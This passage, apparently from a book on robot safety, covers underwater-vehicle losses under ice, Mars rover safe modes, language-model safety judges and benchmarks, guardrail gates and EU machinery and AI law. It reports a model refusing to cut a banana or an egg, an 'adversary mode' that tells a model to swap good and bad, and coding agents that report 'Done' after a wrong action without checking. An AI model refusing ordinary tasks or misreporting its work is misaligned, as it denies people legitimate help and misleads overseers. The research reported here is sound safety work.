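In open water, a robot submarine has a fallback almost as simple as the semaphore's. If its computer detects a serious fault, the vehicle drops a weight and floats to the surface, where it can send its position by satellite and wait for a ship. A vehicle's log from MBARI (2025), a marine research institute in California, records one such release. After repeated alarms for water in the pressure hull, the software activated a burn wire, which an electric current destroys to release the weight. About a second later, the software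 recorded that the weight was gone.

British scientists built Autosub2, a 6.7 m vehicle, to explore under polar ice. Its engineers ballasted it to be slightly buoyant, by 8 to 12 kg, so it floated up whenever its motor stopped, without having to drop anything.

An ice shelf, the floating edge of a continental ice sheet, prevents a vehicle beneath it from surfacing. Griffiths and Trembanis, in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, give a typical thickness of 180 m at the seaward edge. A vehicle that floats up comes to rest against the ice, where no satellite signal reaches it. A tethered robot might retrieve it if it is within a few hundred metres of the shelf's edge. Further in, a team could try to drill down with hot water, but this is so costly and complicated that Griffiths and Trembanis put the chance of recovery at almost zero.

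Autosub2 was lost on 16 February 2005, during its second mission under the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica, about 15 km from the edge and beneath 250 m of ice. Fazackerley (2005), in *'The ice pack may shut the door in our face'*, puts the thickness at 200 m and the vehicle's cost at £1.5 million, and reports that it had headed for the surface after getting into trouble. According to the National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub*, the emergency beacon gave the team an exact position, but they could not reach the vehicle and had to abandon it.

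Nobody could examine the wreck, so the board of inquiry estimated how likely each possible failure was. *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) concludes that a loss of power and an abort command were equally likely causes. The abort command is a fail-safe that ends the mission and sends the vehicle up. If it caused the loss, Autosub2 may have been fit to travel home when it aborted.

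The board concluded that the original fault most probably arose in manufacture or assembly (52%) or in maintenance (25%), and gave design only 14%. It urged special attention to electrical connectors and wiring. It also called the design team's lack of formal procedures for assessing reliability or technical risk a major management weakness.

Griffiths and Trembanis reproduce the fault log of the next vehicle, Autosub3, which lists several aborts in the open sea in 2005 and 2006. Failures in the data network caused three of them, and engineers later found badly crimped joints in the wiring. Another mission ended at a depth of 50 m because nobody had programmed a depth mode. Before one launch, the crew found a distorted part that could have let the abort weight drop out during the mission. Such faults took up some of the ship's time in the open sea, but any of them could have led to the loss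 of the vehicle under an ice shelf.

Engineers can make an abort system very sensitive in open water, as Scythe can with its mowers. Under ice, a sensitive abort system is itself a hazard. One remedy is to make the response depend on the vehicle's location. Marine Technology News' *Exploring Under The ice (& Keeping your AUV in one piece)* describes vehicles made by ISE that choose an escape route based on the stage of the mission. In unknown territory under ice, the safest route may be back the way the vehicle came, even if a shorter one exists.

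Going back requires power, propulsion and navigation, so it is little use after a flood or a power failure. It suits unsettled cases much better, since every part of the vehicle still works and the route has already proved passable. Autosub2 could do something similar. If it was closing on an obstacle less than 100 m ahead, it went back 1 km along its track and tried again, up to 500 m to one side. Off Greenland it needed three attempts to get past the keel of an iceberg. It could not stop and wait, because it had to keep moving forward to stay down. It could circle until its batteries ran out, but deep under the ice it could not contact operators for help.

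### Estimating the chance of loss

Scientists still wanted to send Autosub3 under an ice shelf, and its owner had to decide whether the risk was acceptable. Test records showed what tended to go wrong, but most of the faults had happened in open water, where they did little damage. Griffiths and Trembanis therefore drew up a questionnaire that described each fault and asked experts how likely it was to result in losing the vehicle in each of four environments. The experts also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

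The worked example in the questionnaire was a real fault. In 1999 a software bug appeared seven hours into a mission by Autosub1 in the North Sea. The vehicle stayed at the correct depth but went round and round an oval 125 m long and 75 m wide. The crew easily found it by listening for its acoustic pinger. One expert's estimates were:

| Environment | Chance that the bug leads to loss |
|---|---|
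| Open water | 0.001 |
| Coastal water | 0.003 |
| Under sea ice | 0.1 |
| Under an ice shelf | 0.7 |

In open water, the crew would lose the vehicle only if something else also failed, such as the beacon or the emergency release. Under an ice shelf, the expert considered loss certain if the bug appeared, and put the probability below 1 only because the mission might end before that happened. The ice shelf makes a loss 700 times as likely, although the bug and the vehicle are the same in every row.

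In the full study, *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010) asked eight leading experts in the design and operation of autonomous underwater vehicles to judge 63 faults and incidents from the vehicle's history.

When experts disagree, the result depends on how the researchers combine their estimates. If one expert puts the chance of loss at 0.01 and another at 0.9, the plain average is about 0.46, while a logarithmic pool, which takes the geometric mean of the odds, gives 0.23. Griffiths and Trembanis considered both methods.

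To get from single faults to a whole mission, Brito and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate how many patients survive for a given time. Here, distance travelled takes the place of time. At each distance where a fault occurred, the estimated chance of survival is multiplied by

1 − p/n

where p is the chance that the fault leads to loss and n is the number of past missions that got at least that far.

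Suppose (most of these numbers are invented) that the 1999 bug appeared at 34 km, which ten missions had reached, and a second fault appeared at 60 km, which five had reached. Experts judge that under an ice shelf the two faults would have chances of 0.7 and 0.5 of causing the loss of the vehicle. The chance of surviving a mission of just over 60 km is then (1 − 0.07) × (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.84, or a loss about once in six missions. In open water, where the experts put the chances at 0.001 and 0.002, the same faults would cause a loss about once in 2,000 missions.

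These estimates are better than guessing about the whole mission, because they show which faults contribute most and should be fixed first. But they rest on very little experience of real losses. Griffiths and Trembanis could tell the experts that the manufacturer Hydroid had apparently lost none of about 150 vehicles, while the makers of an underwater glider had lost eight of their first ten. Only two vehicles had gone under an ice shelf, and neither survived its second mission. Griffiths and Trembanis also cite research showing that experts choose values close to 0 or 1 too often. The estimates also omit any fault that has not happened before, because they are based on a list of past faults.

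In January 2009 Autosub3 returned from the last of six missions under the ice shelf of Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica. McPhail, Furlong and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring beneath the PIG Ice Shelf with the Autosub3 AUV*, report that it covered 510 km under the ice in almost four days and went as far as 60 km in, with a narrow escape on the fourth mission. Six safe returns are weak evidence about the accuracy of any estimate of the risk of loss, because a vehicle with a 10% chance of loss on each mission would survive six in a row 53% of the time.

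As a precaution on each of these missions, Autosub3 spent the first five hours (about 27 km at its average speed under the ice) in open water, according to *Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Exploration of the Ocean Cavity*. There the crew could follow its progress and send an abort signal if they detected a problem. Faults that tend to appear early would therefore have appeared where the vehicle could still safely float to the surface. The 1999 bug took at least seven hours to appear, so five hours in open water would not have revealed it.

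Losing an underwater vehicle is also a different kind of harm from a humanoid's fall. Autosub2 endangers nobody where it lies, so it is in a safe state as far as people are concerned. Its loss harmed its owner and the scientists who wanted its data. Griffiths and Trembanis describe an owner who sets an acceptable chance of loss on financial grounds alone, considering the vehicle's cost, how much use it has already given, and the owner's appetite for risk. Financial grounds alone would not be a proper basis for deciding how often a humanoid may fall on a patient.

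### Waiting on Mars

A Mars rover, unlike Autosub2, can usually stop and wait for help. On 2 July 2016 NASA's Curiosity rover went into safe mode, in which it stops its scientific work, keeps itself powered and warm, and waits for instructions from Earth. Engineers concluded that the probable cause was a mismatch in the software for transferring images, and the rover returned to full operation nine days later. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel each way, which would be far too long for a robotaxi at a dark traffic light. Curiosity could wait safely because it was stable on its six wheels, a nuclear generator supplied its power, and the nearest people were tens of millions of kilometres away.

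Waiting can be risky for a rover, even on Mars. When a dust storm blocked the sun in June 2018, the solar-powered rover Opportunity had no better option than to shut down and wait. NASA never heard from it again and ended the mission the following February.

If Curiosity had shut down to wait for instructions while it was landing on Mars in August 2012, it would have crashed. The descent took about seven minutes and a signal took about fourteen to reach Earth, so by the time engineers learned that the rover had entered the atmosphere, it had already been on the ground for about seven minutes. Standing still with most systems off was a safe state only after it had landed, so whether a state is safe depends on the robot's surroundings as well as the robot.

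## Robots that use language models to judge what is safe

NASA's engineers could decide beforehand when Curiosity should stop and wait, but nobody can do that for a robot that tidies living rooms. Some roboticists would instead let the robot judge each situation with a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of human writing, or with a vision-language model, which also processes images.

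Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. A robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove, serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy or point a knife at a person. They call such common-sense requirements "semantic safety" and think there are too many to list, but a model that has learned from many descriptions of kitchens can apply many of them without a list. A robot can also now take its rules in English. They recall that in 2009 roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?"

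This is close to the common sense that J. Storrs Hall wanted for cases like the sliding dime, and it is most promising where written rules give a clear but wrong answer. For example, a current vision-language model has learned from many pictures and descriptions of police tape, and would very probably advise the delivery robot to avoid a taped-off pavement. It is much harder to establish how far people can rely on such advice.

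### Writing a constitution for a robot

Sermanet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, guide the model with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules that they place in front of each request. Asimov's three laws can serve as one. They preferred to derive the rules from everyday scenes:

1. They start with an ordinary picture from a video of a robot or a person doing chores in a home or office.
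2. A vision-language model suggests a change that would make the scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator makes the change.
3. The vision-language model invents several contexts for the new picture, each with good, neutral and bad instructions. It also writes rules against the bad ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
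4. A language model goes through the rules and adds one to the constitution only if it covers something new and does not conflict ethically with the rest.

Context matters because picking up a chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a household robot clearing the dinner table.

The language model then looks for a situation in which a rule would lead to the wrong action, rewrites the rule to allow for it, and repeats this until it finds no more. For example, a robot that obeyed Asimov's first law strictly might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because cutting the patient counts as injury, so the amended law requires it to minimise harm.

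This automates the work of the careful drafter whom Bix imagined listing every object that might count as a vehicle in a park. The program can go through far more cases than a human drafter, but it stops when the model generates no new exceptions, even though others may exist. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that no perfect constitution exists because nobody can fully predict the future, and they write that a robot has to combine its rules with common sense.

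### Measuring agreement with people

To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions. Some come from the altered pictures and others from American hospital injury records, which include accidents few people would invent, such as a mother giving her ten-year-old a teaspoon of dye by mistake. Each question describes a situation and an instruction. People vote on whether the instruction is undesirable, and the model judges whether it violates the constitution. Their alignment score is the percentage of questions on which the model and the people agree.

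They also ran the test in an "adversary" mode, telling the model to swap good and bad but still follow its constitution strictly. This measures how much guidance comes from the written rules and how much from the model's own judgment of right and wrong. The table gives some results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model.

| Constitution | Characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
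| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 128 generated rules | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The main result was the 84.3% in the last row, compared with 58.6% without a constitution. Most of that difference comes from adversary mode, where a model without rules followed its instructions and called good things bad. In normal mode, the best set of rules added only about four points. That comparison isn't like for like either, because without a constitution Sermanet and colleagues had to ask the model a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable. The three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3% in normal mode. Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions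 on questions for which they had 1,140 human answers, so some of the differences near the top may be due to chance.

The written rules helped when the model's own values were unreliable. "Do not exit the fenced area" has the same meaning whether the model is well-meaning or malicious, whereas "do no harm" depends almost entirely on how the model interprets it. But the best constitution is as long as a short novel, so it slows the robot down and is hard for a person to check. Amending Asimov's laws also made them worse, perhaps because each exception gives the model more to interpret.

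Gemini 1.5 Pro also helped to write the test. It generated the dangerous scenes and the instructions, wrote rules for similar scenes, and answered the questions. Sermanet and colleagues used different scenes for the rules and the test, and added some that people had photographed and described. But a hazard that Gemini could not generate would be missing from both the rules and most of the pictures. The hospital records are a better check because they describe real events, although Gemini turned those into questions too.

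### When people disagree

In a live trial, the model judged spoken requests using a camera feed of a table. It approved cutting a banana with a knife and rejected using the knife on a hand. On another occasion, it rejected a request to cut the banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. It also rejected a request to cut an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues count the banana refusal as a failure of common sense. They do not count the egg refusal as one, because some people think it is wrong to use animals for food.

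Scoring a model on how often it agrees with people requires an answer key, and test designers usually get one by leaving out questions on which people disagree. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) asked five people about each situation in ASIMOV-2.0, a second version of the benchmark, and discarded the situations on which too few of them agreed. This makes the scores more reliable but removes many of the unsettled cases, so even a score of 100% would not show how a model handles the discarded ones.

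Sermanet and colleagues suggest that each organisation should hold its own vote and edit the rules to suit its setting. One generated rule required the robot to avoid touching door handles without adult supervision, which might suit a hospital but would be a nuisance in most homes. A vote can settle many Hart-style gaps, since people only need an answer they can accept. Voting works less well when one person has a better claim to decide, and predicting majority opinion more accurately would not fix that. If four out of five voters would let a robot hand scissors to a seven-year-old and the fifth is the child's mother, the robot in her house should follow her answer.

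### From naming a danger to avoiding it

ASIMOV-2.0 tests several steps between noticing a hazard and acting on it. In one example, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, rate its severity, and judge whether telling the grandmother would reduce the risk. Jindal and colleagues tested the leading models of September 2025.

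| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scene | 92.3% correct, on average, for three large models |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | 74% correct for the best model |
| Judge how severe an injury could be after the action | 66% correct for the best model |
| Find the last moment in a video when a robot could have prevented the injury | Within half a second in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
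| Point only to objects that this robot can handle safely | Broke the robot's limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The models did best at describing danger and worse at the judgements a robot needs to act. The last task gave them a picture and a limit such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and they had to estimate which objects were too heavy, too hot or the wrong shape for the robot's gripper. The models were also worse at recognising risks in video than in text, and GPT-5 scored 40 percentage points lower on video. Smaller models that could run on a robot without a network connection generally did worse than large ones.

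Training can reduce these weaknesses. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on only 200 examples in which it had to list every object, check each against the limit and then answer. The trained model broke the limits less often than any of the large models. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google DeepMind's newer model, released in July 2026, outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and let it resume once the area was clear.

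Even a perfect score on described scenes would not fully establish that a robot is safe. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of the safety of robots controlled by AI, points out that a robot's action can immediately change the risks around it, which a fixed list of questions cannot show. For example, a robot that correctly decides to move a hot pan away from a child must then carry the pan safely. The survey therefore welcomes tests that go beyond text.

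Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced a test of this kind, ASIMOV-Agentic. The model under test directs a second model that moves the robot. The first model has to refuse unsafe commands, predict whether a task is possible, and ask a person for help when it is uncertain. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots at work, calls the test necessary but insufficient, because it tests the model but does not certify the whole robot or establish what the robot may do at a particular site.

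In its model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind forbids users to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work, for example in healthcare or transport. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, the company describes stopping a robot when people come close as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### A quick alarm and a slower judge

A large model may need several seconds to reason about a scene, and a moving robot cannot always wait that long. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, divided the work between a fast detector and a slow language model:

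1. Before the robot starts work, a small language model turns descriptions of ordinary scenes into lists of numbers, called embeddings. Scenes with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
2. While the robot moves, the detector computes the embedding of the current scene and compares it with the stored ones. If even the closest match is too different, it raises an alarm.
3. The alarm wakes a large language model, which decides whether the scene really matters and, if so, chooses a fallback from a short list, such as landing at one of several sites.
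4. Until the answer arrives, the robot follows a path from which it can still carry out every fallback on the list.

The detector's score for a scene with embedding e can be written as

s = 1 − max cos(e, eᵢ)

where the eᵢ are the stored embeddings and the cosine is 1 for two that point in the same direction. Suppose the designers set the alarm at a level that 95% of ordinary scenes stay below. About one ordinary scene in 20 will then set it off, which is tolerable because the large model can dismiss a false alarm while the robot carries on.

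The fourth step keeps the robot safe during the delay. Suppose a drone flies at 4 m/s, the large model takes up to three seconds to answer, and the possible landing sites are a flat roof and a field. The drone could travel up to 12 m before the model answers, so its planner can only use paths from which the drone can still reach both sites after those 12 m. The Munich software similarly always keeps one proven way to stop, but this planner must keep several because the appropriate one is not known until the model answers. The more fallbacks there are and the longer the model takes, the more this restricts where the drone can fly.

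In the 2024 tests, the quick detector recognised unusual scenes better than the GPT models of the time, which reasoned about each scene, even when the detector used a fairly small language model. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, describe a system that does much of the slow reasoning in advance. While nothing is wrong, it considers what could go wrong and where the robot could safely go, so that after an alarm it mainly has to plan the route. They tested it in simulation and on a real drone. Gemini Robotics ER 2 can also plan ahead while the robot is moving, which shortens the pauses but does not necessarily improve its answers.

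The planner guarantees that the drone can reach the roof or the field. It doesn't guarantee that the language model will pick the right one, or that the list contains a suitable option. If a crowd has gathered in the field and the roof is on fire, the drone can reach both places, but neither is safe.

### When the model does not know that it does not know

The fast detector gives the robot a way to notice when a case is unsettled, which is the first condition for a safe fallback. It works for scenes that look or sound strange. It will probably flag a lorry carrying traffic lights, but it may not flag an ordinary corridor that is the only way out of a burning building.

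Another method is to measure how sure the model is. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, had a language model score several possible next actions. They used conformal prediction, a statistical technique, to choose a cut-off from past examples so that the actions scoring above it would include a correct one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. If only one action is above the cut-off, the robot does it. If there are several, it asks a person. For example, if the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, it should ask which one.

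The guarantee holds if new situations come from the same mixture as the past examples. This assumption is the one most likely to fail in an unstructured environment. The robot will ask about two bowls if its examples included similar doubts, but nobody knows how often it will be confidently wrong in a new kind of situation. Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Jindal and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Mei and colleagues that models can become more confident in wrong answers as they reason more deeply.

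*OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) provides recent evidence of robots that finish a task in their own way. The researchers gave coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, direct access to a simulated robot's control software and let them work out how to use it. With Claude Opus 5, the system succeeded in 99.0% of trials on one set of tasks, 87.0% on a second and 39.4% on a third, which involved moving around a kitchen. The researchers then analysed 413 failures.

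| Main cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The instruction did not state what counted as success | 79 |
| The test contradicted the instruction | 19 |
| Time ran out while the agent dealt with undocumented behaviour of the machine or its surroundings | 140 |
| The object or force was beyond the robot's limits | 75 |
| The agent made a mistake in perception, control or waiting | 100 |

The first three causes account for 238 failures, or 58%. In 14, the agent pulled a drawer out by 62 to 136 mm and stopped before the drawer hit a bottle. Most people would call that drawer open, but the test required an opening of more than 140 mm, which the instruction did not mention. In another task, the agent correctly put the left-hand coffee pot on the stove, but the test checked the right-hand one. The 140 failures in the third row have less to do with language. They include a freezer door that kept swinging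 shut while the robot fetched the next tray.

These task failures occurred in simulation, but they are relevant to safety because designers can leave a threshold out of a safety instruction just as easily as out of an instruction about a drawer. This is the semantic gap that Burton and colleagues described. In one set of tasks, 59 of the 104 failures came from unstated or contradictory criteria, and all 59 ended with the agent reporting that it had finished and stating its own criterion for success. It had often met that criterion, so it had no reason to register uncertainty or ask for help.

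In another case, the agent made an avoidable error. Asked to put the alphabet soup in a basket, it took a can of tomatoes, checked that the can was in the basket and reported "Done" without ever checking what was in the can.

Chu and colleagues also stopped the simulated clock while the agent was thinking, so the bottle and the freezer door did not move during that time. Some of the agent's programs included their own force limits, but others made movements that would have hit the table. Chu and colleagues therefore want real robots to have separate safety controls, such as motion limits and emergency stops, that do not depend on what the agent writes.

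### Checks outside the model

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue for such separate controls in general. "Foundation models" include language models and similar large networks. The paper distinguishes action safety, which means staying within physical limits such as a maximum force, from decision safety, which means doing something appropriate in the situation. For example, handing someone a knife can be a bad decision even if the robot moves smoothly. A third kind, human-centred safety, concerns whether people find the robot predictable and trust it to the right degree.

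No single check can deal with all of these. A language model can recognize that a knife may be dangerous to hand to someone, which collision-prevention software cannot, but it is too slow to prevent a collision. Kim and colleagues propose two gates that the robot's main model cannot bypass. A decision gate examines each plan and can reject it or ask the user to clarify. An action gate examines each motor command and can change or block it, much as a simple trusted controller can take over from a complex one.

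The decision gate and the action gate have to work together. Suppose a robot is carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks into the kitchen. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would stop with the pan in its hand. In Kim and colleagues' approach, the decision gate would instead pass the hazard to the action gate as a larger distance to keep from the child, for example 1 m rather than the 0.3 m that is enough to avoid a bump. The robot then slows down, goes round the child and puts the pan down further away. If the kitchen is too narrow for that, the decision gate still has to reject the plan or ask a person while the robot holds the hot pan.

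The design is sensible, and the distinction helps show where proofs apply. Engineers can prove that the action gate keeps the robot 1 m from anything it has recognised as a child, but not that 1 m is the right response to a hot pan, or that the decision gate will recognise the danger of an object nobody has thought about. Kim and colleagues presented an argument and examples but did not test a complete system.

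They also acknowledge that a gate that judges meaning will probably use a language model too, and that models from different companies are often trained on much of the same material. If the robot's main model fails to recognize that a certain cleaning product gives off poisonous gas when mixed with bleach, the model that checks it may fail to as well. Sermanet and colleagues had a second copy of a model check dangerous driving commands, and with suitable prompts or constitutions it caught all of them. But their test covered only seven situations, all well-known dangers, such as hitting a pedestrian or ignoring a stop sign.

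### Turning an instruction into a requirement

Engineers can't build or test a gate until someone specifies what it should prevent. Safety engineers traditionally list a machine's functions and ask how each could cause harm, but a robot that accepts any spoken instruction has no such list of functions. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to derive hazards and testable requirements from the instructions.

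The main example is a robot delivering hot soup while a child is playing. The software picks out the risk factors, here the child and the delivery, and looks up their physical properties in a collection written by experts. A child can change direction suddenly, and a delivery has to be steady. The language model then works out how these properties could combine to cause harm. If the child runs in front of the robot, an emergency stop prevents a collision but spills the soup, which scalds the child.

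In the second stage, the language model combines this hazard with the robot's technical limits and relevant passages from safety standards, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots. The resulting requirement limits how hard the robot may brake when it is carrying something hot, even if it is about to collide with something. This requirement is specific enough for an engineer to test.

Chen and colleagues expanded 48 starting situations into 365 hazards. Three human reviewers scored a sample of the hazards without knowing which method had produced them. They gave ARGOS an average of 7.3 out of 10 for uncovering rare or hidden risks, compared with 6.4 for a language model without the extra steps. A language model that reasoned step by step but lacked the experts' collection got only 5.3, because it kept returning to familiar accidents such as slipping. Only another language model scored the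 finished requirements. Its scores are weaker evidence because it had rated the hazards about 1.5 points higher than the human reviewers had.

ARGOS can combine known properties in ways nobody had considered, so it is useful for catching the many foreseeable situations that designers miss, but it can't look up a property that the experts left out. Chen and colleagues intend it to assist safety experts, who would still have to decide whether to accept each requirement.

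A robot carrying soup at 1 m/s can stop in 17 cm if it brakes at 3 m/s², but it needs a metre if it can brake at only 0.5 m/s² without spilling. With the lower limit, it has to slow to about 0.4 m/s before it comes near a child, or it may not stop in time to avoid hitting them. The published requirement for carrying soup gives the braking limit only as a symbol, so someone still has to test how hard the robot can brake before the soup spills.

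## What standards and laws require

Safety limits, such as a braking limit for a robot carrying hot soup, protect people only if something obliges manufacturers to meet them. Lawmakers, like designers, must write rules for situations they cannot list in advance. They have tried four approaches: list the hazards and confine the robot to a set task; require the manufacturer to argue, with evidence, that the robot is safe enough; set a general target, such as driving as well as a careful person; or allow the robot onto the market and make somebody pay for any harm. In 2009, Weng and colleagues recommended combining rules that apply before an accident with liability after it.

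An invented case helps to compare the four. A water main bursts and floods a pavement, except for a strip about a metre wide along a garden wall. A delivery robot cannot tell how deep the brown water is, so it stops on the dry strip and asks its operator what to do. Nobody answers for 20 minutes. A man in a wheelchair cannot get past, so he goes down a driveway into the road, where a cyclist runs into him. All the robot's parts are working, and it has not touched anyone.

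### Listing hazards and bounding the task

The oldest approach comes from factories, where ISO 10218 (current edition 2025), the international standard for industrial robots, requires engineers to go through a list of hazards, such as crushing and unexpected start-up, and protect people against each one. ISO 13482 (2014) applies the same method to personal care robots, including robots that fetch things in the home or carry people. Its list includes wrong decisions by the robot, but naming that hazard does little to solve the problem. Engineers can measure how hard a gripper squeezes, whereas "wrong decisions" covers everything from spilling soup to crossing police tape, so someone still has to work out which decisions could go wrong.

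The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, makes the method a legal requirement. It applies from 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026), a sourcing company's guide for importers. Until then, a 2006 directive governs new machines. The Regulation should cover most delivery robots and humanoids, but it excludes cars, which have their own approval rules, and many "household appliances intended for domestic use". Lawyers could dispute whether a humanoid that tidies living rooms is such an appliance.

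Under the Regulation, a manufacturer must set the limits of the machine's use, identify the hazards, and estimate how likely and how severe injuries could be. It must then deal with each hazard in a fixed order, changing the design if possible, adding protection if not, and warning the user about whatever risk remains.

Nearly all these duties cover only foreseeable hazards. The detailed requirements apply only to hazards that exist "under the conditions foreseen by the manufacturer or in foreseeable abnormal situations". They still cover an obvious hazard that the manufacturer failed to imagine, because what is foreseeable does not depend on what one company thought of, but they do not cover a hazard that nobody could have foreseen.

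Flooded pavements are easy to foresee, so the delivery robot's maker would have to consider water. It is less obvious that they would have to consider the robot standing still in the only dry place, because the Regulation defines a hazard as "a potential source of injury or damage to health", and a stationary robot doesn't seem to fit that definition.

A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not perform actions "beyond its defined task and movement space". This limit protects people even from causes that nobody foresaw, just as the fence round an industrial robot protects people outside it whatever made the arm swing. Such a machine also may not change its own safety settings, even while it is learning, if the change could create a hazard, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The movement limit has a drawback in the flood, because a robot that may use only the pavement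 cannot move into the road to clear the dry strip, although it could back away.

The Regulation defines 38 terms, but "self-evolving" is not among them. A robot that adjusts its own software as it works surely qualifies. It is less clear whether the term covers a robot whose neural network was trained before it left the factory and has not changed since. The word "evolving" suggests that it doesn't, but the text also covers "partially" self-evolving behaviour, which is vague enough that it might include such a robot.

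The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of machinery that an outside body must assess. Two of them are safety components and embedded systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions and have self-evolving behaviour. If a network that stopped learning at the factory doesn't count as self-evolving, its maker may be able to avoid the outside assessment. This is the kind of gap H.L.A. Hart described, where a rule's wording doesn't settle a case, and the European Commission or a court could close it with a one-sentence clarification of the term.

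The Machinery Regulation also deals with people who supervise mobile robots from a distance. Where the requirement is relevant:

- the robot must alert its supervisor to "unforeseen or dangerous situations" that need intervention;
- the supervisor may only stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see where it is moving and working;
- the robot's own control system must keep performing its safety functions whatever the supervisor orders;
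- the robot must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

These rules are sensible, and the third would have helped on East Oltorf Street if it had applied to cars and if watching for a stop arm had counted as a safety function. In the flood, the robot would have had to alert somebody who could back it off the dry strip. But the Regulation sets no time limit for the reply and no maximum number of robots for each supervisor. The last rule could also cause trouble if the mobile network fails, because a whole fleet may lose its supervisors and have to stop wherever it is. Under another clause, a lost connection must not cause a hazardous situation, so the designers would have to find a way of stopping that satisfies both.

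Walking robots cannot easily meet some of the Regulation's requirements. A power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation, and an emergency stop must not create additional risks, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on somebody. Where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, the Regulation requires the design to come as close to it as possible. The draft standard ISO 25785-1 may eventually give manufacturers a clearer idea of how close that is, at least in factories.

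### The AI Act's fail-safe plans

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so fail-safe plans are optional. The Act's preamble describes them as mechanisms for safely interrupting operation when something is abnormal or the system leaves predetermined boundaries. Such mechanisms help only when interrupting operation is safe, and they don't protect a robot that has already stopped in a dangerous place.

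Article 15 does not yet bind anyone, and it will never apply directly to most robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties on high-risk systems because the technical standards were late. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

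The Omnibus also removed machinery from the part of the Act where Article 15 applies directly, a part that never included cars. For machinery, the Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that this leaves safeguards for workers uncertain. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. Manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can only explain how to meet a legal duty, not create one.

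They are right that nobody yet knows what the new requirements will contain. But the decision to move machinery adds no further delay if the Commission keeps to its deadline, because the rules for AI in other regulated products have also been postponed by a year, from August 2027 to August 2028.

The Machinery Regulation also covers part of the forklift example. From January 2027, software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines must record data on their safety decisions and keep that data for a year. The data is used only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies, and the requirement gives the forklift driver no right to see it.

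The Omnibus's new definition of "safety component" may matter more for unsettled cases. AI in a product is high-risk only under certain conditions, one of which is that the AI is a safety component or the product itself. Under the new definition, a component qualifies if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks, or if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people or property. Functions intended solely for convenience or automation do not qualify under the first criterion.

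Suppose a delivery robot has a route planner that its maker intends only to get parcels delivered. The planner sends the robot through police tape, exactly as its instructions imply. An engineer who distinguishes faults from unsettled cases would probably say the planner had not malfunctioned, and it might then fall outside the definition, but a judge might well disagree.

### Making the manufacturer argue the case

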